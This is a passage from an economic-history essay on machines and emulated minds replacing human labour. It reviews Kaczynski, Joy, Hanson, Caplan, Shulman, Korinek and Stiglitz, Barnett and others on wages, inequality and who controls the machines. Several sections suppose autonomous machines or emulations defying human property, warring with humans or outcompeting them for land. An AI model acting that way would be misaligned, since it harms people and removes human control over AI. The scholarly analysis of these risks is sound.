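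Moravec cheerfully described much the same process to Platt. People would buy a housecleaning robot because they wanted one, then upgrade to one that could learn. Eventually they would have a robot that explained why they should not do something they wanted to do. When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that humans would merge with robots, Hillis similarly said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may be right, but that is little comfort to someone worried about dependence, since people would become dependent by getting used to each change.

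The weak step in the argument is the inference that people who do not understand a decision have no control over it. Most patients could not make their surgeon's decisions, but they can see whether they got better, ask for a second opinion or sue. People would lose control if nobody could judge the results, or if every second opinion came from the same sort of machine. Kaczynski does not show that either would happen. He also declines to guess how the machines would behave, so this half of the argument leaves people at the machines' mercy without identifying any particular harm, a description that would also fit Asimov's benevolent Machines.

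If people do keep control, Kaczynski expects ordinary citizens to control their own cars and computers while a tiny elite controls the large systems. He thinks an elite already does, but that intelligent machines would give it better techniques for controlling everyone else and end its need for their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A more humane one might use propaganda to reduce the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone's needs, give everyone a wholesome hobby, and treat or engineer anybody who was still dissatisfied. Kaczynski says these people might be happy, but he compares them to domestic animals.

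This half of the argument assumes obedient machines, because an elite whose machines ignored it would not control the large systems. The machines could pass Christiano's test for alignment, with the elite as their operators, and most people would still end up dead, without descendants or kept as something like pets. Most people would live much better under a kinder elite, but they could not insist on kindness because they could withhold nothing the elite needed.

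Kaczynski gives hardly any argument that the elite would be tiny. Moravec had assumed that the electorate would keep control, and Albus, a government automation researcher whom he cited, had proposed giving every citizen shares in the automated industries. To rule out these outcomes, Kaczynski needed to show that votes and shares would stop giving people power once their work did, but he says only that the masses would be superfluous. Kulveit and colleagues later supplied the missing argument, that states have served their citizens because they needed them.

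He also treats the elite as if it were one person with one character, and the passage leaves out competition between elites. Rival elites could compete for popular support, or a generous one could lose ground to a rival that spent nothing on its population. The passage also does not cover how the elite would make its decisions. The systems would be as complex for the elite as for anyone else, so it too might come to rely on the machines' judgement and end up approving plans it did not understand.

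The claim that a life of hobbies would need "treatment" to make it bearable depends on Kaczynski's theory that people need to pursue and attain serious goals, which he called the power process. Bostrom's golfers are some evidence against that theory. If they are as happy as they seem, they don't need treatment, but they could still play only as long as the elite let them use the land.

Joy spent most of the essay on a different danger. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would let an accident or a small group release something that copies itself. He proposed relinquishment, in which people would give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and he took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as a model. If it worked, relinquishment would prevent both of Kaczynski's outcomes, because nobody would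 have the machines. Joy admitted that companies were developing these technologies for profit, and that checking on them would require inspection on an unprecedented scale. He did not propose a way to share power if the machines were built anyway.

### Brown and Duguid on institutions

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused him of tunnel vision for considering technology without the society around it. They pointed out that forecasters in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and people living near Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable a year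 earlier, but by 2000 consumers were boycotting them and the chemical company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

They also thought that worries about robots were premature, because robots could not learn in any significant way and computers had no more common sense than before. This claim is now badly out of date, since machines learn and hold conversations well enough to do a great deal of office work, but the reply's point about society does not depend on it.

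Brown and Duguid's examples can be tested against Kaczynski's passage, which they did not discuss. Nuclear power is a fairly poor guide to dependence on machines. People turned against it partly because of accidents that everyone could see, whereas they would come to depend on machines because the machines' decisions kept turning out well. The regulators and courts that might object would be using the machines too. Genetically modified crops support Brown and Duguid better, because consumers refused them without waiting for a disaster, so people can evidently reject a product that works. But the refusal was only partial. Joy's essay, published the same month, reported that more than half the world's soybeans already contained genes from other forms of life.

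How well the reply answers Kaczynski's scenario of elite control depends heavily on timing. A boycott hurts a company that needs customers, and a protest worries a government that needs votes or workers. Kaczynski's elite needs none of these, so citing the success of past protests assumes a dependence on other people that he denies. But people would still have their jobs and votes while the machines were being developed. During those years, institutions could spread ownership widely or strictly limit whoever ran the large systems, which would undermine his assumption that a few people end up in control.

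Brown and Duguid argued that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the futures they predicted by alarming people into action. Malthus is a doubtful example, since better farming and smaller families probably owed little to his warning. The argument also assumes that people can still act once they are alarmed. In Moravec's forecast, people could act as long as their votes controlled the companies' taxes, while in Kaczynski's they would have to act before the elite stopped needing their work.

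## Hanson's 1994 argument that copied minds would drive down wages

Robin Hanson published "If Uploads Come First" in the magazine *Extropy* in March 1994, when he had nine years of AI research behind him and was in his first year as a graduate student in economics. The workers in the essay are emulations of people, so they need wages, unlike Moravec's robots. Hanson applied simple economic theory to them and concluded that wages would collapse and that copies of a few people would do most of the work. He also thought that nearly everyone alive before the emulations arrived could end up richer.

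### Copying before designing

Hanson's argument starts from the guess that intelligence might be one of the hardest things to design, so computers could match the power of a human brain well before anyone knew how to program them to think like one. Researchers who understood only the brain's small parts could then copy a whole brain. Until they did, human labour would stay valuable however good the tools became, and most of the world's wealth would consist of people's ability to work. These emulations would therefore arrive in an economy that still depended on human skills, and they would run on hardware that was already fairly cheap.

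AI now looks likely to arrive before copied minds, but Hanson's argument that wages would fall requires only that workers be cheap to copy, so it applies to AI too. In a footnote, he recommended the same financial precautions in case AI came first. His argument about values is harder to apply to AI because it concerns people deciding what sort of life is worth living.

Hanson thought that slow reproduction kept modern people from being poor. He relied on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), which models how natural selection acts on what people want. In the model's equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that best promote reproduction with the resources available, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. Modern people are far from this equilibrium because their economies have changed much faster than one generation replaces another. Emulations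 could reach it quickly, since their numbers could grow as fast as factories built computers for them, provided someone paid for the computers.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and does not care whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her favourite painting, while the copy would start from scratch, perhaps with a loan to buy its computer and body. She might plausibly agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy's wage then has to cover the cost of the loan and leave the minimum income that such a life requires. If *w* is the yearly wage, *L* the yearly cost of the loan and of running the hardware, and *m* the minimum income, she makes a copy whenever

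*w* ≥ *L* + *m*.

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that a copy's loan and electricity cost $10,000, and that one lawyer's copies each need another $20,000 to be glad they exist. The first copy has $70,000 to spare, so the lawyer makes more. The growing supply of lawyers lowers the wage, and she stops when it reaches $30,000. But a second, equally capable lawyer would be glad to live on $2,000 a year beyond those costs, so she keeps making copies until the wage is $12,000. The first lawyer's copies then have only a tenth of what they wanted to live on. Human lawyers leave the trade because they have to buy food and housing. There are still more contract lawyers than ever, but most are copies of the second lawyer.

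In an ordinary labour market, one person willing to work for $12,000 hardly affects anyone else's pay, because she can fill only one job. If she can be copied, her copies can fill every such job, so the wage falls to the lowest that any capable person will accept, however unusual that person is.

The argument holds only if there are at least a few such people, enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. A single family of copies with no rivals could keep its wages up by limiting its numbers, much as a software company charges more for a program than another copy costs to make. Hanson later gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage for each type of job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training an emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If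 a legal education costs $200,000 and 10,000 copies share it, each copy has to earn back only $20.

Because copies share the original's training, workers could face competition from emulations even if nobody in their trade has become one. An emulation from another trade could borrow the money, learn the work once and then make copies. Hanson expected some trades to be safe for longer than others. Janitors would be safer than programmers because early emulations would lack good bodies. Work that depends on originality might also be safer, since thousands of near-identical colleagues might do it badly.

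One objection is that emulations also buy things, so their spending should raise the demand for labour and support wages. In a July 2000 mailing-list post, *Re: Upload Economics*, Hanson (2000) replied that a formal growth model he had since built gave the same result when it included this demand. The copying condition suggests why. If extra spending lifts the lawyers' wage from $12,000 to $15,000, the second lawyer makes more copies until it falls back to $12,000. In *Re: No AI for Nano*, sent the same day, Hanson allowed that the first company to make emulations might use its intellectual property to keep wages higher for a while, until competitors found substitutes.

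### Selection among the copies

Hanson argued that the copying would not run out of willing workers, even though few people today would work for bare subsistence, because those who were willing would multiply. Suppose that 99 emulations out of 100 refuse to make copies at the going wage, and that the other one agrees and doubles her numbers every month. After ten months there are 1,024 of her and still only 99 of the others, so the typical worker has quite different values even though nobody has changed her mind.

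Lenders would speed this up by looking to finance emulations of people who are capable, adaptable and content with very little, because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson also thought that if drugs or even torture could produce suitable values, somebody would probably use them, trying one method after another on copies of the same saved mind. He did not recommend this, and he suspected that ordinary people already differ enough to make it unnecessary.

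Hanson expected selection to favour, in the long run, emulations who got the highest return on their money, whether they spent it on new copies, new skills or leisure, rather than the poorest possible workers or those keenest on copying. An emulation who made many copies of herself just for company would soon have a great many penniless copies, while one who was reluctant to copy would own a shrinking share of total wealth. Holidays would survive if they improved later work enough to pay for themselves. Piano lessons probably would not survive unless people paid to hear the music. Children would also be a poor investment, since copying an adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

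Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose that a copy costs $10,000 to set up in a risky business, with one chance in ten of making $500,000. On average, ten attempts cost $100,000 and return $500,000, but nine of the copies run out of money and their creditors evict them from their hardware. Most people would turn this down because they would see eviction as death. Others might compare it to forgetting a party after drinking too much, since they would lose only what had happened since the copy was made. The second group would take the gamble and end up with most of the money.

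The AI researcher Carl Shulman thought that competition would push this much further. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) pointed out that a firm could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it when the task was done, so the firm would never pay for a tired worker. Copies who minded being deleted would cost more to employ, so Shulman expected the market to fill with groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that ordinary contracts would achieve most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before copying itself that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for it, and agreeing to this requires much less than devotion to a group. The two disagree about how strongly competition would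 select among emulations, but in both accounts a strong wish to go on living is a commercial disadvantage.

This is a fairly mild form of value erosion, at least at first. The successful emulations have values that some real person held before the copying began, and Hanson expected them to be glad to be alive even when life was hard. But most people want much more than to be alive, and there would be less and less of that in the population that replaced them.

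### Where the money goes

Hanson argued that ordinary people could still gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year from her job and $5,000 from savings spread across property, company shares and firms that lend to emulations. If her job disappears and the boom multiplies the income from her savings by twenty, she has $100,000 a year. Her neighbour, who had the same job but no savings, is left with no income.

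Much of the woman's new income comes out of the emulations' wages. In the lawyer example, $10,000 of every $12,000 goes to the loan and the hardware. Shulman added that if renting hardware at first costs less than skilled emulations can earn, people will keep making copies until the rising rent meets the falling wage. The computers' owners then collect the higher rent.

For this to work, the law would have to let lenders protect themselves, for instance by refusing credit to any emulation whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted. People would also need to own a mixture of assets before the change came. Hanson suggested that they sell a fraction of their future wages for mutual fund shares while those wages were still worth something. He admitted that many people might not bother and would then demand that politicians fix their mistake. In that case, he thought politicians should tax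 emulations and copying and give the money to those who would otherwise lose, rather than impose a ban. He conceded in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied in large numbers to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", whose share of the world's wealth and population would keep falling. He still opposed delaying the technology, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held it back. The change would then be more sudden when it came, and the first few people copied could fill more of the jobs before anyone else had a chance.

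The bioethicist James Hughes called this a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. In a published email debate with Hanson in 2006, Hughes said that most people had little confidence that they would be better off once their labour had lost its value. Owning mutual funds did not reassure him, because he thought unaccountable elites controlled his political institutions. He wanted a guaranteed basic income. Hanson replied that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest. He also asked whom Hughes meant by the poor, since a million copies earning $1,000 each would be very poor as individuals but have an income of a billion dollars as a family.

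### Do the copies harm one another?

Hanson wrote in the essay that falling income would not be bad from the copies' own point of view, because they choose many poorer copies over one richer one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. Hal Finney, a programmer who had commented on drafts of the essay, doubted that their choices show this. In *Re: Upload Economics*, Finney (2000) supposed that every emulation would rather live among a thousand copies making a million dollars each than among a million copies making a thousand dollars each. Each might still have good reason to make one or two more copies, since the harm to wages would fall mostly on the others, and together they would reach an outcome that none of them wanted. Finney also asked whether the humans' riches were really just value transferred from the copies.

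Hanson answered that this was only a "pecuniary" externality, an effect on other people that works entirely through prices. Someone who makes a better product hurts competitors but helps customers, and in a competitive market there is a net benefit. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, later worked through a similar case in *Population, Land, and Movies* (Caplan 2011). He imagined having a million children and so lowering wages by $1 an hour. Every worker outside the family loses $1 an hour and whoever hires that worker gains $1, so the wage change has no net effect outside the family. The children also need land, which raises rents, so landowners gain and tenants lose.

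The economic historian Gregory Clark had objected that half of all families in most societies own no assets, so lower wages would certainly hurt them. Caplan (2011), in *Clark’s Muted Malthusianism*, called this a distributional effect, "nothing more". That is correct as accounting, but Finney was asking about distribution. Nearly all the emulations sell labour and own very little, so they lose from the transfer, and most of the gains go to people who own assets.

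Hanson also told Finney that some form of redistribution would leave every creature better off, emulated or not. Copying would make it difficult to carry out. If a government pays every emulation $500 a year, a new copy can accept $500 less in wages and still find life worth living, so people make more copies until the wage falls by $500. The grant then supports a larger population at the same standard of living. To make the existing emulations richer, the government would have to limit copying or pay only people on a fixed list.

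Hughes was quite willing to limit copying because he thought that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thought that creating someone with a life worth living is good, and that preventing vast numbers of such lives must weigh against any policy that greatly raises wages. Finney's example depends on the same question, because its larger population contains 999,000 people who would not otherwise have lived. Anyone who counts their lives as a benefit may prefer that population.

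A limit would also be hard to enforce. In the debate, Hanson imagined that hardware for one emulation costs $1 a year and that the law sets a minimum wage of $100. John Smith, an emulation, needs 10,000 workers for a new business. Legal employees would cost him $1,000,000 a year, but 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, officials might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation, and every country would have to take part. Hanson and Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, which is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. In 1994, Hanson had also worried that thieves who stole a single copy of someone could run millions of copies as slaves on hidden computers.

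### Rich humans and poor robots

Caplan did not at first see why incomes should fall, and asked at Econlib (2009) why growth could not continue forever in virtual reality, where everyone could be emperor of a private universe. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth* that an economy doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. There are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. He concluded that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could grow, after which only restraint would keep income per head from falling.

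By May 2011 Hanson and Caplan had come to what Caplan called near-complete agreement. Caplan summarized it at Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought that population growth makes people better off. Wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Hanson made the same forecast in Overcoming Bias' *On Clark And Caplan* but, unlike Caplan, counted emulations as descendants. He therefore emphasized that most of our descendants would live near subsistence, although the tiny fraction of future people who are not robots might stay rich. He thought this would mostly be a good thing.

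Although Caplan's slogan contrasts people with robots, his argument distinguishes owners from workers. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* restated it as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, and remarked that this was Karl Marx's forecast. Khoth, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that wages would fall to a robot's subsistence level, which is probably lower than a human's, so a person who owned nothing could not live on them. If Clark is right that half of families have no assets, the agreement that humans would be rich is true only on average, and a great many people would not share in the wealth.

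### Would emulations respect human property?

The owners are safe only if the emulations respect their property. Hanson compared the danger of a revolt to the danger that our children will refuse to pay for Social Security, or that short people will kill all the tall ones. He argued that short people don't do this partly because they can't tell who would be killed next and partly because they have close friends who are tall. He thought segregated groups were more likely to rebel, so he wanted emulations to live and work among humans, and to borrow and lend through the same institutions.

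The comparison is weak in several ways. Short people do not give most of their earnings to tall people, and the two groups depend on each other's work. Friendship would also be difficult at the speeds Hanson considered. Some of his emulations think about 260 times as fast as a human, so a human who took a minute to answer a question would keep an emulated friend waiting for what felt like more than four hours.

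Caplan himself had come to doubt that humans and emulations would stay at peace. At Econlib (2016), he argued that if emulations have human psychology, a small risk of conflict in each emulated generation becomes a very high risk over one human generation. If emulations run 260 times as fast as humans, 260 of their generations pass in one human generation. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of war with the humans, the chance of at least one war is about 93 percent. Caplan expected the risk to rise over time, because the emulations would soon have their own identity and social networks, while the humans would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Caplan thought it more likely that humans would copy the most docile people and keep the copies as slaves, which would protect human property but be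 terrible for the copies.

Eviction is another reason to expect trouble. Shulman had raised it in a 2008 post, *"Evicting" brain emulations*, which accepted Hanson's forecast of subsistence wages. In MinibearRex's (2012) summary for the forum LessWrong, slightly better emulations would keep displacing older ones, who would be unhappy to lose their hardware and might be smarter, faster and more united than the humans. An emulation that will die if it cannot pay rent has little reason to respect the landlord's property rights. Hanson's proposal to agree terms in advance helps only if the copy still accepts those terms when the rent is due.

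Hanson's better argument for secure property is that the emulations would need it themselves. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he pointed out that they would want courts and property rights to stop other emulations from robbing or enslaving them, and everyone might trust a court less if it let them rob humans. This gives emulations a reason to respect human property, but only as long as they see an attack on it as a threat to their own. Governments have often confiscated the wealth of one unpopular minority while enforcing everyone else's contracts, and humans, as a small class of idle landlords, would be an obvious target.

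## Economic models of machines that replace labour

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener called an automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever feelings it might have. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves has to accept the economic conditions of slaves, so he expected unemployment bad enough to make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. In the revised edition, he said that meetings with business managers had made him somewhat more hopeful. In a similar passage, which appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he called competition the key word. He thought that machines doing people's work might be very good for humanity, but would cause trouble for people who have to go on selling the same work.

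Economists later built formal models of this competition. The emulations in Hanson's 1994 essay were people who earned wages and paid debts, but the machines in these models are mostly property that works as intended, so their earnings go to their owners.

### The wage ceiling

Wiener did not say how far wages would fall. An employer will not pay a person more than it costs to rent a machine that does the job equally well. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, an equivalent machine rents for $200,000 a year, and the rent halves every two years. Suppose also that machines make the economy grow so fast that invested capital doubles every two years.

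| Year | Machine's rent | Wage, at most | $50,000 invested in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 6 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $400,000 |
| 8 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $800,000 |
| 10 | $6,250 | $6,250 | $1,600,000 |

For four years the machine makes no difference to the worker's pay, although its rent has fallen by three quarters. Then the ceiling starts to bind, and six years later the job pays $6,250, which is all that a worker with no assets has to live on. A colleague who invested $50,000 at the start and left it alone has $1.6 million, growing by more than $600,000 a year, and no longer needs the job. A third colleague who invested $1,000 has $32,000. All three did the same work for the same pay, so the whole difference comes from their savings.

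As with emulations, the savings have to be spread across many investments, and a rush to rent machines could stop the rents from halving.

### Why wages could rise before they fall

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), wanted to explain why machines had mostly raised wages so far, and why they might nevertheless lower them later. The simplest version of the model has the production function

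*Y* = *A* *L*ᵅ *K*ᵝ *M*ᵞ

*Y* is the economy's output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labour and *M* ordinary computers. *K* covers all other capital, from factories to education. Each exponent shows how much output rises when that input grows. If labour's exponent, α, is 0.25, then 1 percent more labour yields about 0.25 percent more output. Because the function multiplies the inputs, more of one makes the others more valuable, as when a better spreadsheet program makes an accountant worth more.

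Hanson then split labour into two parts, *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to take a person's place. Such a machine does an accountant's job itself, rather than helping the accountant as an ordinary computer does.

At first, intelligent machines cost too much to be worth building, so *U* is zero. The competitive wage is α*Y*/*H*, so it rises with output per person, and cheaper computers help raise it. Eventually, computers become cheap enough that an investor can earn as much by building a machine worker as by building an ordinary computer. Investors then keep adding machine workers, and wages fall as fast as computer prices unless interest rates rise very rapidly. This is the copying condition from Hanson's 1994 essay in another form. Hanson noted that earlier forecasters had compared workers with horses, which carriages made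 more useful and cars later replaced. Bostrom used the comparison again in 2014.

Growth speeds up for the same reason that wages fall: the economy can now manufacture workers. If technology improves at rate *a*, the human population grows at rate *h* and computer prices fall at rate *d*, steady growth in Hanson's model is

(*a* + α*h* + γ*d*) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year and population growing by 1.5 percent. In the model, computer prices halve every two years, which makes *d* about 35 percent. Without intelligent machines, output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines do the work, labour's 0.25 is added to the computers' 0.02, and human population growth drops out of the formula. The numerator of the growth rate rises from about 2 percent to 10 percent and the denominator falls from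 0.48 to 0.23, so output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

In this version machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson therefore tried another in which jobs differ in how much better people are at them, and computers first take over the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Automating one job makes all the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time while automation spreads. Automation could still spread quickly. If jobs are ranked by people's advantage, and that advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years if output per person grew by 22 percent a year over that time.

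Wages need not collapse if the owners of capital want something that only people can provide. Hanson's example is the status of having a real human servant. If such work keeps labour's exponent at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output. This resembles the feudal arrangement that Moravec thought voters would not tolerate, although the servants would be increasingly well paid.

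Hanson called the growth estimates conservative, but he cited his own extrapolation of historical trends, whose median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. This did not happen, which counts against the extrapolation more than against the model, because the model gives no date. The model depends on computer prices falling indefinitely. For human incomes to rise while wages fall, humans must also own a fixed fraction of capital, which Hanson assumed without explaining what would preserve it.

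### Poorer children

Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, found that machines could make every later generation worse off even if they replaced only unskilled workers. Everyone in their model lives for two periods. The young own nothing and do unskilled work, save half of what they earn, and invest the savings in machines and in their own training. When old, they live on the income from both. Output is

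*Q* = π *N*ᵃ *S*¹⁻ᵃ, with *N* = *L* + *uM*

Here *L* is unskilled labour, *M* is machines, *S* is skilled labour, π is overall productivity and *u* is the productivity of the machines. As in Hanson's model, the plus sign means that machines compete with the young, who are unskilled, and the multiplication means that they are useful to the old, who are skilled.

In the numerical example, *u* jumps without warning from 1 to 10, and the wage of the young drops from 5.10 to 2.53. The old do very well because they own both the machines and the skills. But the young do the saving, and with half the wage they save half as much. The next generation therefore starts with fewer machines and less training, and the wage falls to 2.03 and stays there. Output rises from 18.11 to 51.88, then falls to 22.66 as the stock of machines and skills shrinks. On the model's scale, lifetime welfare is 11.22 for the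 generation that is old when *u* jumps, compared with 5.76 for the generation before it, 5.70 for the one after it, and 4.58 for everyone born later.

"Misery" is a slightly misleading word for this. In the model, people in the later generations consume about 1 unit when young and over 20 when old, whereas people before the change consumed about 2.6 and 13. The later generations consume more in total, but the welfare measure heavily penalises such uneven consumption. For a reader who cares mainly about poverty, the young are still a concern, because they consume about two fifths of what their predecessors did at the same age.

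Machines lower the unskilled wage only if they are good substitutes for unskilled workers and what the two produce together is a poor substitute for skilled work. The wage is also more likely to fall if skilled workers receive a large share of income. If a model includes the machines' productivity in the symmetrical way that economists often use for convenience, higher productivity always raises the unskilled wage. Sachs and Kotlikoff thought this convenient assumption partly explained why economists had been so reluctant to take the Luddites seriously.

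The proposed remedy is a single levy. When *u* jumps, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old, keeps them, and pays most of their earnings to each new generation of young workers. Everyone gains, including the generation that pays, which still scores 10.48, while later generations score about 16. The levy works well partly because it is a surprise, since people who expected it might have bought fewer machines. It also makes the young depend on the government, which gives them 5.15 while work brings in only 2.03, so they would lose most of their income if a later government kept the money.

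Other economists extended the model. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, found that a better robot is more likely to harm young workers and their descendants when people save little. In some versions of the model, a small improvement does harm but a large one helps in the long run. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us*, described smart machines undermining their customer base, so that more supply eventually produces less demand, much like Moravec's warehouses full of goods that nobody can afford. They also found that forcing companies to make their technology open source could make matters worse.

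### When the winners can compensate the losers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, asked when new machines could produce a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. They imagined an insurance market for people who do not yet know whether they will be workers or inventors. These people would want insurance against being workers whom machines replace. If everyone had bought it, the inventors would pay the workers by contract, and the result would look just like redistribution. Nobody can buy this insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something not yet invented. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that people who oppose redistribution in the name of free markets have misunderstood what an ideal free market would do.

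Without insurance, whether workers can be compensated depends on the cost of transferring money to them. Suppose a machine makes its owners $10 billion richer and workers $4 billion poorer. If the government can transfer money at no cost, the owners can pay the workers $5 billion and everyone is better off. But if only 30 cents of each dollar taken reaches the workers, making up their loss would cost more than $13 billion, more than the owners gained. The workers would then be rational to oppose the machine. In an economy with other serious faults, such as farmers being unable to borrow to move to the cities, even costless transfers may not be enough.

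Korinek and Stiglitz used a very simple model in which output is *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), so a unit of machine labour *M* is equivalent to a unit of human labour *H*. One more machine earns its own wage and makes labour slightly more plentiful relative to capital *K*, so the existing workers and machines lose exactly as much as the owners of capital gain. The owners did nothing to earn this windfall, so in principle the government can tax it away without weakening anyone's incentives. In practice, officials would have to distinguish capital bought before the machines arrived from capital bought afterwards.

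In the long run, wages depend on what else is scarce. If people can build as much capital as they like, it may grow as fast as the number of machines and leave wages unchanged, although labour's share of income goes to zero. If production also needs land, wages fall and landowners receive the gains. Compensating workers should then cost the economy little, since a tax on land cannot reduce the amount of it. If the government cannot compensate workers directly, it could shorten patents so that the benefits of an invention reach consumers sooner.

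Korinek and Stiglitz said in a footnote that they were leaving the politics of this to other work, but they did make two political observations. Increasingly rich innovators might use their money and influence to resist redistribution. Innovators also had an interest in publicly funded education during the industrial revolution because it supplied them with skilled workers, and they might lose that interest once machines were smart enough. This is one of the mechanisms in *Position*, which appeared eight years later and describes it on a larger scale.

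### If people do not own the machines

In their closing section, Korinek and Stiglitz dropped the assumption that humans own the machines. They considered intelligent machines that act for themselves and compete with humans in what they called a Malthusian race. The machines produce ever more efficiently, and each generation is cheaper to make than the last, while raising a child takes about as much food and housing as ever.

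At first this looks like an ordinary boom. The machines mostly consume things like silicon, which people hardly use, and trade with them makes humanity richer. As the number of machines grows, their demand raises the prices of land and energy until people can no longer afford enough of either. Even without starvation, the human population would fall if people decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

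Korinek and Stiglitz suggested a kind of reservation for humans. A law could forbid humans to sell the land they already own to machines, so that rising prices would not drive them off it. Without the law, impatient humans would be tempted by the machines' offers. The plan also requires the machines to respect the law, which Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote is only an assumption. If the gap in intelligence grew too large, humans might be no more able to enforce their property rights against machines than a two-year-old is against adults.

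Earlier in the paper, people lose their wages but own obedient machines, and a tax can repair the damage. In this ending, nobody owns the machines, so the case belongs with Moravec's wild intelligences. But the landless family that robots outbid in Moravec's forecast is in trouble either way, because the price of the field is the same whether the bidder is a free machine or somebody's property.

### Below subsistence

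In a January 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that AI able to replace people in every task could push wages below what a person needs to survive. He uses a production function like Hanson's, with land added. If the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in both capital and workers, most of them machines, raises output only about five hundredfold because the amount of land is fixed. Each additional worker then adds about half as much output as before, so wages halve unless better technology has doubled productivity.

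Barnett thought technology might well stay ahead for many years, but not for ever, because growth eventually meets physical limits, as Hanson had told Caplan. Once progress slows, wages fall towards a machine's subsistence level, which Barnett expected to be lower than a human's, as did Caplan's reader Khoth. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. The equation contains no dates, so these figures are personal guesses.

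Economists sometimes answer that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, which means that they can specialise in the work where machines outperform them least. Barnett accepted the principle but denied that it protects wages. Suppose that in a day a person can write 1 report or draw 2 designs, while a machine can write 100 reports or draw 1,000 designs. The person should write reports, because they give up only 2 designs for each report, while a machine gives up 10. But if there are so many machines that a design sells for 10 cents, nobody will pay more than about a dollar for a report, since a machine can write one in the time it takes to draw 10 designs. The person would then earn about a dollar a day. Barnett added that low wages need not mean hunger, since people might live on dividends, government payments or charity.

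Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about wages. In this model, too, machines can do every kind of work, and a worker's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace that worker. But computing power remains scarce enough to have a positive price, so this cap stops falling. Restrepo also argued that total wages cannot end up lower than before AI. If 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce 1 percent of what all workers used to produce. In a competitive economy the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must have been earning at least that much before moving.

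Labour's share of income still shrinks almost to nothing. Restrepo cited estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. All the brains on Earth would then supply a negligible part of the total computing power. People as a group would earn as much as before, but the economy would be vastly richer, and its output would barely fall if they stopped working.

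Hanson and Restrepo differ mainly in what they assume to be scarce. Hanson assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output, and that computers get cheaper without limit. Restrepo assumed neither, and acknowledged that the argument about the AI-free zone fails if the people in it need land, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He added that wages and land rents together would still rise, which would benefit a farmer who owns land but not necessarily a tenant.

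### What the 2026 figures can test

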